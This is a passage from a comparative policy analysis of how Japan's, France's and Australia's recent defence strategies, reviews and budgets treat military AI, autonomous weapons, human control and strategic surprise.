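If the vessel carries anti-ship missiles and uses AI to recognise other ships, the project needs a legal and policy review because the AI's output affects a weapon. The reviewers would want to know how the vessel would tell warships from the many fishing boats in the East China Sea. A plan in which an officer ashore approves each shot should pass, but one in which the vessel chooses its own targets after losing radio contact might not.

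The difficult case is the one between these, in which a commander decides in advance what the vessel may fire at and where. The head of AMIAD described the same method for drones that are being jammed. Japan's guidelines require an "appropriate level of human judgment" and a responsible chain of command but don't specify how much judgement is appropriate. Officials described this part of the test as current policy that they might revise as international discussions continue.

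If the vessel passed, the technical reviewers would ask whether the prototype's operators knew when its ship recognition became unreliable, and whether its training data included rough seas and bad weather. They would also check that the engineers had kept records that others could verify later, and that the prototype had a safety mechanism in case the AI failed. An appendix suggests tools for these checks from a collection published by the US Department of Defense.

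The procedure is more detailed than anything in Canada's AI strategy, but its first step, classifying a system's risk, depends on where officials draw the system's boundary. They could classify software that recommends targets to a headquarters as low-risk if they treat it as separate from the missiles, because it fires nothing itself, though its advice might decide whom the forces attack. If they treat the software and the missiles as one system, it would face the full review. The guidelines also cover only research and development, so as written they wouldn't apply to software bought ready-made. For its joint command, the ministry wants to get decision-support software quickly by using existing foreign technology (p. 24 of the 2027 request).

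### From declarations to checks

The guidelines put into practice international commitments that Japan had already made. The most detailed is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which isn't legally binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024. Its ten measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of Japan's technical requirements correspond to one of these measures.

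Japan also supported the outcome of REAIM, a summit on responsible military AI that the Netherlands held in February 2023. More than 60 states agreed there that military AI must comply with international law (p. 25 of the AI policy). The third source is the long-running talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. In 2019 the experts at those talks adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible. The experts still have not agreed on a definition of the weapons. In May 2024 Japan submitted a paper opposing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, and the ministry based its legal and policy review on that paper.

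All these promises concern a state's own conduct, so they do little for Japan if a state that ignores them builds something much better.

### The money

The 2024 policy includes no budget figures, and the first AI spending after it was small. According to a ministry spending review sheet, the ministry's programme for introducing AI, which covers outside advice and staff training, received ¥118 million (less than US$1 million) in fiscal 2025.

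The ministry put much more into uncrewed systems, with ¥100.1 billion in the draft budget for fiscal 2026, according to its March 2026 paper on transforming the forces. It plans to build SHIELD, a layered coastal defence of uncrewed systems, during fiscal 2027. The fiscal 2026 budget also has ¥973.3 billion in contracts for long-range missiles, nearly ten times the amount for uncrewed systems, according to a finance ministry summary.

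In its budget request for fiscal 2027, Japan's defence ministry asks for about ¥13 billion for the AI items it has priced, three-quarters of it for the drone that will fly with the next fighter. It asks for ¥234 billion to develop the fighter itself. The comparison between AI and fighter spending will probably change, because the decision-support software and several other large AI items have no price yet.

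In a draft of its next five-year programme, the government was considering about 52,000 uncrewed systems for fiscal 2027 to 2031, including roughly 10,000 long-range drones for attacking targets on land. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that AI and uncrewed systems together would cost about ¥7 trillion, six times the figure in the current programme. 新浪军事's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026) traced the plan for more than 50,000 machines to Kyodo, Japan's main news agency, so that number doesn't rest only on Chinese state media, which have reason to play up Japanese rearmament. Officials hadn't decided how to fund the programme.

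This would cost ¥1.4 trillion a year, comparable to what Japan now spends on its largest programmes. Most of the money would presumably go on airframes, hulls, engines and warheads. But if each of the 52,000 machines needed its own operator, the operators would equal more than a fifth of the SDF's present strength. The plan therefore relies on AI much more than AI's share of the cost suggests.

### Revising the three documents

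Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government decided to replace all three of the 2022 documents years ahead of schedule. In March 2026 the ministry briefed an expert panel on the background to the revision, including the new ways of fighting seen in Ukraine and the shortage of personnel. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party submitted proposals in June, according to China Military Online's *Japan's rush to revise its three strategic documents* (2026), a hostile source but usable for dates. The government had not released the new documents by early December, the month in which Brookings' *Japan’s national security* expected them.

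The strongest claims about AI came from the ministry's science advisers. The Defense Science and Technology Board's *AI技術進化に伴う安全保障環境の変化について* (2026), an April report that doesn't represent the ministry's official view, describes AI as having moved from answering questions to reasoning and then to acting. An AI agent can take a goal, break it into tasks, use other software to carry them out and choose what to do next (p. 2). This is close to identifying a problem on its own, which the 2024 policy considered beyond AI.

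The board concluded that AI was starting to run the whole decision cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, which people used to run. It expected AI to propose strategic options at the top of government and people to approve them (p. 4). It also warned that AI was speeding up scientific research and could bring new threats such as biological weapons (p. 5). The board regarded all this as a change in underlying premises, not only an improvement in weapons and tactics (p. 1). It recommended that the ministry consider concentrating long-term investment on AI for the decision cycle.

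The official papers were more cautious but took a similar direction. In the annual defence white paper, approved by the Cabinet on 4 August, the government described a new era of warfare driven by AI, drones and other technologies, and planned to work more closely with technology companies and start-ups (Robson and Kusumoto, 2026, *Stars and Stripes*). A month later, the ministry published its analysis of the conflict between Iran and the US-Israeli side. It concluded that combining large numbers of drones with AI had become an established way of fighting, and that the SDF must keep pace with the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). In 2024, Canada was also worried about falling behind the United States in this way.

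In November the government told ruling-party lawmakers that the new documents would centre on "denial", much like Australia's 2024 strategy. The documents would also address "new ways of warfare" involving AI and drones, according to *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026), a Jiji Press report.

On 27 November the ministry replaced the 2024 policy with its *Defense AI Vision*. In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, Kojima (2026) quotes its aim of moving from individual uses of AI to changing how Japan exercises its defence power. He finds the old policy somewhat restrained by comparison. The ministry also wants to avoid relying too heavily on any one supplier, though it accepts that Japan won't make everything itself. Kojima thinks even avoiding that reliance will be hard, given how far American companies dominate AI.

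The ministry also changed its wording on human control. In 2024 it required human involvement, while its new AI Vision says "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (The Straits Times, 2026) described this as stronger language. The new wording is stronger on accountability, but it might allow more autonomy than the old, because a commander can bear responsibility for thousands of machine decisions without having looked at any of them. However, the Vision also tells staff to keep using their own judgement and not accept AI recommendations blindly, which suggests less autonomy.

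Observers disagree about whether Japan is moving too slowly or too fast. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025) called Japan's progress "cautious but steady" and predicted that the 2024 policy would speed up existing projects. The ministry's science advisers wanted more investment. The Japanese Communist Party is strongly opposed, and its newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (2026) objected that the ministry would use AI, probably American, to direct strikes on foreign territory. One of the party's legislators warned that Japan's principle of using force only in defence wouldn't bind an AI system. For now people choose the targets, so the principle still binds them, but the objection becomes stronger as commanders have less time to check the AI's proposals.

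### The 2024 policy against the five tests

General AI doesn't appear in the policy. The ambiguous word *han'yō* ("general-purpose") occurs only in a footnote about the programming language Python (p. 20). But officials did plan to introduce generative AI while minimising the risks (pp. 26 and 27).

The policy contains no dated forecast. The closest is its claim about AI deciding the shape of warfare "in the near future", which the ministry attributed to others.

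The defence ministry's AI policy changes no planning assumption because of AI, and a departmental policy can't be expected to. The new security documents are more likely to do so. In August 2026 the ministry wrote that events had moved faster, and in more complex ways, than it had assumed in 2022 (p. 2 of the 2027 request), and it put AI first among its priorities. But ministers may still treat AI only as something to buy in response to these events, and not as a reason to change an assumption.

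The policy also fails the spending test because it assigns no money. The ¥7 trillion draft would come closer to passing than any Australian, Canadian or French plan up to 2024, but the sum covers drones as well as AI.

The policy covers errors, bias, misuse and attacks on the ministry's own AI. It repeats civilian advice to prevent robots from going out of control (p. 23). The ministry also promises to cooperate with Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 to develop ways of evaluating AI. These measures would make the ministry's own systems safer. Officials mentioned China's AI-equipped drones (p. 2) but had no plan for a sudden Chinese lead in AI. Two years later they requested money to detect cyber attacks that use frontier AI (p. 21 of the 2027 request), a small first step towards preparing for other people's most capable models.

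## France's 2025 national strategic review

In his New Year address to the armed forces on 20 January 2025, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an update of France's national strategic review. He assigned it to the Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale (SGDSN), which coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister, and wanted a text by May, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2025). The update came out on 14 July as the SGDSN's *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* (2025).

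The review covers diplomacy, the economy, policing and public health as well as the armed forces, so its scope is much wider than that of AMIAD's work or the navy's AI plan. Macron signed the foreword. The review sets eleven objectives for 2030 and lists measures for reaching them. More than 20 of its 567 numbered paragraphs mention AI.

According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, told deputies in November 2025 that his office's task had been to coordinate the review, not to write all of it. This may be why the chapters treat AI so differently. One passage describes it as a threat to France's rank in the world, and another as a translation aid for diplomats (para 515).

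### A major war by 2030

France bases its planning on one scenario, a major war in Europe's neighbourhood by 2030. French forces would fight abroad alongside allies while an adversary attacked France itself with sabotage, hacking and disinformation (paras 7 and 155). Officials didn't think a large conventional attack on mainland France was credible (para 112). The main threat is Russia, which aims to add 300,000 soldiers, 3,000 tanks and 300 combat aircraft by 2030 (para 26). Officials regarded a new Russian attack in Europe within three to five years as a central hypothesis (para 113).

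This is a large change for a country that since the 1990s had mostly fought smaller wars in Africa, the Balkans and the Middle East. The 2025 National Strategic Review also states that Europeans must now plan for a conflict with much less American help (para 117), which it calls a "changement de paradigme" (paradigm shift) for most European allies (para 118).

As in Australia, a short deadline favours weapons that manufacturers already know how to make. In paragraph 154, the 2025 National Strategic Review calls on France to rearm immediately, get ready for a war between 2027 and 2030, and prepare to remain master of its own destiny in 2040 to 2050, all at the same time. AI could matter most over the longest of these periods, but the review doesn't describe what AI might be able to do by then.

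### Lessons from Ukraine

Macron wrote in the foreword that drones had become an extension of every fighter in Ukraine, that satellites connected every soldier, and that French thinking would have to change deeply. He also described a technological revolution happening at the same time, which included AI, electronic warfare, space and quantum technology.

The main lesson that the 2025 National Strategic Review draws from Ukraine is that effective forces now combine advanced weapons with large numbers of simple ones that are cheap enough to lose (para 105). A long-range attack drone may cost a few tens of thousands of euros, while a missile that shoots it down can cost more than a million. An attacker with enough drones can use up the defender's missiles and then attack with its more advanced weapons.

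Officials therefore wanted to balance very advanced weapons, which they still considered indispensable for winning, with large numbers of drones, robots and cheap munitions (para 433). France would have to run big weapons programmes and short, cheap production cycles at the same time (para 143). Officials asked the ministry to decide how much performance it could give up to get equipment sooner and more cheaply (para 232). Low-cost drones would support "more conventional" weapons (para 241), so they would add to the existing forces rather than replace them.

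None of these paragraphs mentions AI, although it could help cheap drones get past jamming and need fewer operators. Officials came closer in paragraph 146, where they called robotics and a high degree of autonomy essential. They also expected to automate some military jobs because of France's declining population (paragraph 423), much as Japan does. The omission is understandable, because in mid-2025 people were still piloting most of the drones in Ukraine, and the shortage of shells and missiles was more obvious than any shortage of software.

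### Targeting, levelling and new weapons

The 2025 national strategic review describes military AI most fully in paragraph 106. It says that the use of AI has grown exponentially and that AI has become a "force de transformation" in military affairs. Its two examples are choosing targets and directing strikes. Armies have always done both, so this is the enabler view in stronger language. Doing these jobs much faster can still cause problems, because a headquarters that finds targets ten times as quickly will use up its shells sooner.

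In the same paragraph, the review warns that governments and other groups are using AI more in hybrid campaigns, which mix military and non-military pressure. It describes a potential for proliferation and "nivellement technologique" (technological levelling) in the short term, with weaker groups able to do things that used to require a strong state. It raises a similar concern about hacking, calling the risk of proliferation "évident" ("obvious", para 92).

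The review's most dangerous example is in paragraph 462, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. It calls for France to watch for new biological and chemical threats that AI makes easier to produce. An AI model could, for example, help someone with little training find out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. If that allowed small groups to make weapons that only states could make before, deterrence would work poorly against those groups. This is the review's clearest case of AI creating a new danger and not just speeding up an old activity. The review proposes a modest response, which is for France to preserve its research, intelligence and technical expertise in the field and to follow developments.

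Cheap AI models can help small groups catch up with states, while the most capable models increase the lead of the United States and China. A middle power like France could therefore lose ground to small groups and to the leading powers at the same time. The 2025 national strategic review describes these two risks, levelling and being left behind, forty paragraphs apart and doesn't connect them.

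### Is "déclassement" a discontinuity?

In the review's most serious statement about AI, SGDSN officials wrote that a delay in acquiring new technologies, "notamment l'intelligence artificielle" (notably artificial intelligence), could cause "un déclassement stratégique majeur" (a major strategic downgrading) for France and its European allies (paragraph 146). The navy cited the same risk in its AI plan.

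A fall that large could upset the balance of power, but a strategic discontinuity also has to be sudden, and officials wrote nothing about how fast it might happen. Countries can lose rank slowly. Between 1871 and 1914, Germany's population grew from about 41 million to more than 65 million while France's barely changed. France could respond gradually over those four decades, with longer military service and an alliance with Russia. The change was much more sudden when Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906. It made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, and rival navies had to rethink fleets they had already paid for.

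The wording of the review, including *retard* (a delay or lag), suggests a slow decline. The review also refers to staying in the technological race and catching up (para 104), and to Europe falling behind in both growth and research (para 109). The French government (2025) had used similar language in its plan to make France an AI power. In the foreword, the prime minister called DeepSeek a Chinese meteorite that had restarted the AI race, and wrote that France and Europe couldn't let others leave them behind. Both papers roughly recommend moving faster to catch up.

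Officials also narrowed the warning in their next sentence, writing that it applied particularly to "l'appui aux opérations" (support for operations). If they had expected AI to change the ranking of the great powers, they would probably have started with a larger concern, such as its effects on the nuclear deterrent or on the speed of weapons research.

Paragraph 146 names the United States and China as competitors because of their massive investment in technology, but the enemy in the review's war scenario is Russia. France could fall far behind both competitors in AI and still be ahead of Russia, so the paragraph has little bearing on the war that French forces are preparing for. It is more about France's place among the industrial powers and comes under the heading "Guerre économique et technologique" (economic and technological war).

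The paragraph can arguably be read as a warning of a discontinuity, since officials called the acceleration of technology a vital issue for France and Europe. A gap in AI might also become impossible to close, for example if the leading countries used AI to speed up their own AI research or stopped selling their best models abroad. Officials were worried about French industry's dependence on foreign cloud and AI companies (para 150), but they didn't argue that a lead in AI could help a country extend that lead.

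The review's plans for quantum computers show how officials prepare for a shock when they have a specific one in mind. The review calls the quantum computer a "rupture potentielle" (potential disruption) (para 461), because a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. France is therefore funding its own machines, with prototypes due by 2032 (para 551). It also plans to move to encryption that such a machine shouldn't be able to break (para 281), which would protect France even if China built one first.

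The review describes the two technologies in similar terms, but its plans for them differ. It also counts AI among "technologies de rupture" (para 550) and lists generative AI among recent disruptions and innovations, next to messenger RNA (para 108). France intends to keep up in AI, and the review has no fallback equivalent to the new encryption in case it can't.

### From the warning to the measures

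The previous review came out on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released. Officials acknowledged in 2025 that its ten objectives had not formally included scientific and technological excellence (para 440), and they made it the eleventh. The first part of the new review covers what had changed since 2022, so its passages on AI show how much more important officials thought the technology had become. However, they kept all six broad functions that the 2022 review had given France's defence and security policy, from deterrence to influence, and wrote that these had proved their relevance (para 160). Canada had likewise kept its armed forces' missions unchanged in 2024.

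Of the review's objectives, the new one follows most clearly from paragraph 146. Under it, the review lists 14 technologies that France should master nationally, in some cases with trusted partners (para 454). They include AI, stealth, directed energy and new forms of energy. France would also become a "leader" in AI across the whole chain, from mathematical theory to computing infrastructure and use (para 456). The review gives no date for this and no way to tell whether France has succeeded. It also calls for sovereign data storage and dedicated supercomputers or data centres (para 457), and for better security for digital technology (para 458).

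France would find it very difficult to lead across the whole chain. Officials named Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the companies that dominate advanced technology (para 107), and France's own military supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips. A more limited aim, such as leading in a few military uses of AI, would have been easier to pay for, and progress towards it would have been easier to check.

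In the last part of the review, officials attached dates to many of the measures. These are the main ones for AI:

| Measure | Paragraph | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More AI and cyber security experts at ANSSI, the national cyber security agency | 531 | From 2025 |
| Joint AI laboratory for VIGINUM, which detects foreign interference online | 527 | Late 2025 |
| Government roadmap for priority technologies, notably AI and quantum | 550 | 2026 |
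| Faster construction of a "combat cloud" that shares data between units | 533 | By 2028 |
| Additional and renewed computing power for military AI | 533 | From 2028 |

Paragraph 533 would make the most difference to the forces. It is meant to speed up decisions during operations and bring AI to soldiers on the front line. The 2028 date for new computing power fits AMIAD's expectation that its first large machine would be out of date within a few years. But a three-year wait is hard to reconcile with the claim in paragraph 146 that a delay in AI could cost France its rank, and officials might have been expected to explain why 2028 was soon enough.

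Officials gave ministries six months to write their own detailed roadmaps (para 473), which may contain more on AI.

### Protection against surprise

France carries its nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft. The 2025 National Strategic Review states that having both protects the deterrent from an unforeseen breakthrough in air defence, missile defence or submarine detection (para 179). If an enemy learned to find the submarines, the aircraft would still be a threat. Australia's spending plan offers no comparable protection for its own submarines, which also depend on stealth.

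This protection works best against breakthroughs that come one at a time. AI might produce several at once because it is useful for so many tasks. Software that made submarines easier to find could also make aircraft and missiles easier to track, so an enemy might learn to stop both kinds of weapon at the same time. Officials didn't discuss this possibility. It may be remote, but it matters because the deterrent has to last longer than any other part of French defence.

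Officials also expected more strategic surprises in general (para 205). They wanted to continue war games and early warning work, including the successor to Red Team Défense, a programme in which science fiction writers imagined future threats for the armed forces (para 388). Military intelligence is to assess how well France's competitors can innovate (para 380). Any of these could cover a sudden lead in AI, and adding one to the list of scenarios would take very little work.

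### What deputies and critics made of it

The National Assembly's defence committee held hearings while officials were preparing the review. On 26 March 2025 it heard from Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025), Jacques, the committee's chair, introduced AI and cyber security as both civilian and military fields, in which the armed forces draw on civilian inventions. He said the ministry had a strategy for adopting such inventions, notably since the creation of AMIAD.

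Jacques's description is accurate, and if companies make the important advances, a defence ministry needs a view of where those companies are heading. The 2025 National Strategic Review names OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies with dominant positions in new technology (para 107). But it doesn't mention that both aim to build general AI, or assess whether that aim is credible.

Critics of the review focused on subjects other than AI. IRIS (2025), a French research institute, counted 50 uses of "Russia" and 29 of "Russian" in the English version. Its analysts also asked what "bold choices" France wants Europeans to make. In *National Strategic Review 2025*, a commentary for the think tank Institut Montaigne, Leblanc (2025) criticised the review's "conceptual vagueness" and the fashion for calling threats hybrid. He also asked how the government could justify its urgent need for a €64 billion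 defence budget by 2027.

Leblanc's complaint about vagueness applies well to the language on technology. Macron and his officials used "révolution" to describe technology, European defence, strategy, weapons buying and the use of data. They used the word so widely that readers can't easily tell which revolutions would change a plan. Louis Gautier, a former head of the SGDSN, also said in an interview about the review that a military revolution was unfolding before our eyes.

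### The updated spending law

Officials had written in the review that defence budgets would have to rise (para 475). Parliament adopted an update of the military spending law on 1 July 2026, and the government published it on 18 August, according to Großwald's *France's Updated LPM Is Law* (2026). The update adds €36 billion for 2026 to 2030.

Reports give two totals for 2024 to 2030, €449 billion and €436 billion. The difference goes back to the original law, in which parliament set the forces' needs at €413.3 billion but planned only €400 billion in budget funding (Journal officiel, 2023). Defence spending should reach 2.5 percent of GDP in 2030, according to Xinhua's *France publishes updated military programming law for 2024-2030* (2026). The defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, said the extra money gave France the means to "maintain its standing in Europe and the world". Paragraph 146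 reflects the same concern with rank, but here the remedy is rearmament in general.

These totals do not show AI spending separately. The ministry had earlier planned to spend about €2 billion on AI by 2030. Raising that to the cost of the new aircraft carrier, around €10 billion, would take another €8 billion, or more than a fifth of all the new money.

The law's purpose makes such a large shift unlikely. In the annexed report that deputies debated in May 2026, the government explained that the money would go to the capabilities most critical in the short term, without starting to change the format of the forces (Assemblée nationale's *Rapport annexé* (2026)). The war scenario still guided discussion later that month, when Jacques opened the committee's hearing with an SGDSN director by raising the prospect of a high-intensity conflict in Europe by 2030 (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu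 n° 71* (2026)).

Parliament also moved the deadline for a new strategic exercise from 30 June 2028, set in the original law, to 30 July 2027. The updated law requires the government to consult parliament (Journal officiel, 2026). A new president will have taken office only weeks before the deadline, so most of the preparation would have to happen before the election.

### The review against the five tests

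The SGDSN's review doesn't name or describe general AI. The nearest term is *intelligence artificielle générative* (generative AI), in paragraph 108. The omission matters more in a national review than in AMIAD's work or the navy's plan.

The review gives dated forecasts on subjects other than AI. It forecasts that China will have about 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035 (para 37). It also plans for France to be four degrees warmer by the end of the century, and therefore calls for every public policy to be made with the next 30 to 50 years in mind (para 219). Its only timeframe for AI is the "short term" in which AI might spread dangerous abilities, which is too vague to count as a dated forecast, as is the "near future" in Canada's defence policy.

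The review also fails the test on planning assumptions. Officials now expected that a major war in Europe might come by 2030 and that American help might be much smaller, but their reasons were unrelated to AI. Technology did change their view of what forces to buy. After seeing the war in Ukraine, they concluded that France needed cheap weapons in large numbers, but they attributed this change to drones, missiles and industrial production.

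The 2025 National Strategic Review lists areas where the armed forces should speed up purchases, including munitions, drones, air defence, electronic warfare, fighter aircraft and transport aircraft (para 535). AI isn't on the list, although some of the money for command systems and drones will presumably pay for it. Neither the review nor the spending law's totals include a figure for AI, so France doesn't pass the funding test.

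The review partly addresses the dangers of advanced AI. In early 2025 the government opened INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure, which the SGDSN runs jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (para 260). Its members include ANSSI and the computer science institute INRIA. With their skills and its direct access to security officials, INESIA could test new models for dangerous abilities, including help with hacking or biological weapons, and warn the government early. Canada's and Australia's papers up to 2024 mention no similar body.

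But in the review, INESIA has the narrower job of strengthening France's work on the cyber security of AI (para 280). ANSSI's new experts are likewise to assess whether AI systems are secure (para 531). This would help to stop an enemy from corrupting a French model, but it wouldn't necessarily show that a model had aims of its own or that a foreign laboratory had pulled far ahead. The request to monitor AI-assisted biological and chemical threats goes further, because it concerns what other people might do with AI. The review addresses a rival's sudden lead only through the warning in paragraph 146 and the hope of keeping up.

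## Australia's 2026 strategy

Of the four governments, only Australia's has published two full defence strategies since ChatGPT came out. Richard Marles, the defence minister, launched the second on 16 April 2026. It has the same chapter titles as the first and much of the same wording, according to *The 2026 National Defence Strategy*, a commentary by the Perth USAsia Centre, a think tank.

The 2026 strategy gives the armed forces nearly the same five tasks as the Australian Department of Defence's *National Defence Strategy 2024* (2024). The last task has changed from helping maintain "the global rules-based order" to helping protect and uphold "global rules and norms". Since officials kept so much of the old text, they probably added the new passages on AI deliberately.

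### AI in the account of the threat

The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) lists four features of Australia's situation in its overview. One is technological progress, along with "the changing character of war, including advances in AI and autonomous systems". In 2024 the government's section on technological disruption covered missiles, warships, submarines and cyber attacks but didn't mention AI.

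Military writers often distinguish the nature of war, which they regard as constant, from its character, which is how people fight at a given time. Machine guns and radar changed the character of war. The phrase therefore commits the government only to the view that its forces will fight differently, which is compatible with seeing AI as an enabler.

Officials went further in the strategy itself. They wrote that AI presents "the most significant potential for technological disruption in the coming years", according to John Harvey, a retired air marshal with a doctorate in computer science (Harvey, in *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*). Harvey reports that they also described AI as already transforming war and changing the role of human decision making.

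Neither the 2023 review nor the 2024 strategy contains a statement as strong. The sentence ranks AI above hypersonic missiles, lasers and quantum technology, which were all priorities for defence science in 2024, when AI was not. But the ranking doesn't show how large an effect officials expect AI to have. They could rank it first because they expect it to shorten some staff work or because they expect it to make whole classes of weapon obsolete, and the two cases would require very different forces.

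The government now also mentions AI when it describes China. According to SLDinfo's *Australia’s 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026), it lists AI-enabled systems among the advanced weapons that China unveiled in 2025, along with hypersonic anti-ship missiles, stealth attack drones and laser systems. Harvey reports a broader concern with China's research on AI, quantum technology and advanced semiconductors. Advanced chips largely determine who can train the most capable models, so a government worried about a sudden Chinese lead in AI would want to watch China's chip supply closely.

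### The 2024 forecast, two years later

In paragraph 1.30 of the 2024 strategy, the government predicted that the decade's greatest military gains would come from better integration of existing and emerging technologies. The new sentence about AI is compatible with that prediction, even though it singles out one technology. AI could be the most disruptive technology and still mainly benefit the armed forces that organise themselves best around it.

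Marles's views still seem close to the forecast. In August 2026 he said recent wars had shown that countries which innovate faster and adopt technology more effectively will have an advantage. He attributed that advantage to speed and adoption rather than to having the best AI.

News outlets differed on one word of Marles's statement. Information Age's *Australia unveils high-tech defence roadmap* quoted him as promising such countries a "decisive advantage", while the trade site EX2 and the security news site Cyber Daily both had "decision advantage". The second is a military term for understanding a situation and choosing a response before the enemy does, which is a narrower claim than an advantage that could win a war. It is probably what Marles's office wrote, because the department uses the term for some of its command systems.

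The strategy's examples from Ukraine also concern speed. Harvey reports that the government sent a team of military analysts there and drew on their findings. The government cited Palantir's AI-enabled targeting, which shortened the time between finding a target and attacking it. Ukraine also uses AI to sort more than 50,000 raw video feeds from the front each month, far more than people could watch.

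*Misreading the Map*, in the newsletter Geomastery, questions whether these lessons apply to Australia. Its example is Griselda, a Ukrainian targeting system that the strategy also cites. Griselda worked where sensors were dense and the front was stable enough for the AI to learn the enemy's habits. Australian forces would more likely fight across thousands of kilometres of ocean, with few sensors, unreliable communications and an enemy that had studied Western AI. If good data explains most of Griselda's success, Australia should buy sensors before AI.

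That is a strong argument about priorities, but the government is also buying sensors. Its investment programme includes space sensors, surveillance aircraft and the Jindalee radar network, which bounces signals off the upper atmosphere to detect objects far beyond the horizon. The department could use exercises to test whether these would supply enough data for AI targeting at sea.

### The new programme

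The government plans to spend about A$425 billion on equipment and infrastructure in the decade to 2035–36, compared with A$330 billion in the 2024 plan for the decade to 2033–34. It describes A$53 billion of the ten-year total as additional investment, some of which is to come from selling defence land and from alternative financing. In the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2026), ministers expected defence spending, as NATO defines it, to reach 3 percent of GDP by 2033.

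These are the main sums from the overview of the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026). The other lines already include the money for autonomous and uncrewed systems, so adding it to them would count it twice.

| Item | Planned to 2035–36 (A$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Undersea warfare, including nuclear-powered submarines | 94–130 |
| Frigates, destroyers and other maritime capabilities | 62–77 |
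| Targeting and long-range strike | 28–35 |
| Space and cyber | 27–38 |
| Guided weapons and explosives | 26–36 |
| Missile defence | 21–30 |
| Command and control | 14–19 |
| Autonomous and uncrewed systems | 12–15 |
| The Accelerator | 3.8–4.3 |
| AI | No separate sum |

The space and cyber line also pays for satellites and electronic warfare, and the overview gives no separate figure for cyber. Several lines probably include some AI spending. For example, command and control covers "decision advantage and intelligence systems", and one of the Accelerator's three listed projects is to process intelligence data for missions.

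Funding for uncrewed systems rose, but its share of the programme barely changed. Open Forum's *Send in the drones* put the increase since 2024 at A$2–5 billion, which implies a 2024 figure of about A$10 billion, or 3 percent of the 2024 programme. The 2026 figure is between 2.8 and 3.5 percent of the 2026 programme. The Accelerator's share fell slightly, while planned spending on guided weapons rose by more than half. The low and high estimates for undersea warfare differ by A$36 billion, more than twice the budget for uncrewed systems.

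Australia plans to spend up to A$7 billion more on defence against drones, bringing its total for drones and counter-drone defence to as much as A$22 billion, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Australia to invest up to $7 billion in counter-drone defence*. AI can help by telling small drones from birds, but much of the counter-drone money is likely to go to radars, jammers and interceptors.

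### How far the uncrewed systems depend on AI

Up to A$8.1 billion of the funding for uncrewed systems is for aircraft, up to A$4.5 billion for vessels and up to A$2.4 billion for land systems. Smaller drones account for A$2.2–3.1 billion of the total. The department's overview doesn't separate the cost of AI from the cost of airframes and hulls, but how long a machine must operate out of contact with people roughly indicates how much AI it needs.

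Ghost Shark, the large uncrewed submarine, probably depends the most on AI. It would be close to useless out of radio contact without software to navigate, avoid obstacles and decide which sounds matter. Ghost Bat, the uncrewed aircraft that flies with piloted ones, can receive orders from a nearby crew. But the crew would be busy in a fight and an enemy would try to jam the link, so the aircraft has to handle much of the flying itself. The Bluebottle is a surface vessel that can stay in touch by satellite, so it could carry its sensors along a set route with fairly simple software.

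The Accelerator is also funding loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. A human operator can control them throughout the flight, as many do in Ukraine. They need AI mainly when jamming cuts the link to the operator, which is also when it is hardest to determine who chose the target.

Autonomy doesn't always require modern AI, though. Torpedoes could home in on a ship's noise in the 1940s. Harvey adds that engineers can use machine learning while designing a weapon and then install the result as fixed rules. The weapon learns nothing in service, but no person wrote its decision rules, so a buyer who asked whether it "uses AI" could reasonably get either answer.

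The investment programme lists Ghost Shark alongside the crewed submarines and Ghost Bat alongside the F-35A fighter. The government hasn't presented either as a reason to buy fewer crewed submarines or fighters. Its uncrewed systems add to the planned force, much as France intends its cheap drones to support its more conventional weapons.

### The science strategy of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 the government released an 86-page strategy for defence research, the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). It has six priorities, as in 2024, but the list has changed:

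| 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-range fires; hypersonics | Long-range fires and hypersonic weapons |
| Directed energy | High-energy lasers |
| Trusted autonomy | Autonomous systems |
| Quantum technology | Quantum technologies |
| Information warfare | No longer a priority |
| Not a priority | Artificial intelligence |
| Not a priority | Undersea warfare |

Geomastery calls AI the government's "first innovation priority", but AI is fifth in the department's list. Officials may have listed the priorities alphabetically elsewhere, as they did with AUKUS projects in 2024, so neither position is strong evidence of AI's importance.

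Information Age reported that officials hope AI research will improve decision-making, command and control, targeting and the response to cyber threats. These uses would make existing forces faster or more accurate without requiring general AI. Cyber defence could be an exception if AI finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

Officials dropped information warfare at an awkward time, because AI makes it much cheaper to produce convincing propaganda in any language. Harvey cites an assessment by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, that the defence strategy gives little more than token attention to AI-enabled "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to influence what people believe and decide. Some of the old research may continue under AI or in the intelligence agencies, but the government has removed the heading where outside researchers would have looked for it.

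The addition of undersea warfare could be useful even if it leads to no new weapons. Government scientists with priorities in both AI and undersea warfare are well placed to estimate how soon AI could make Australia's submarines easier to find.

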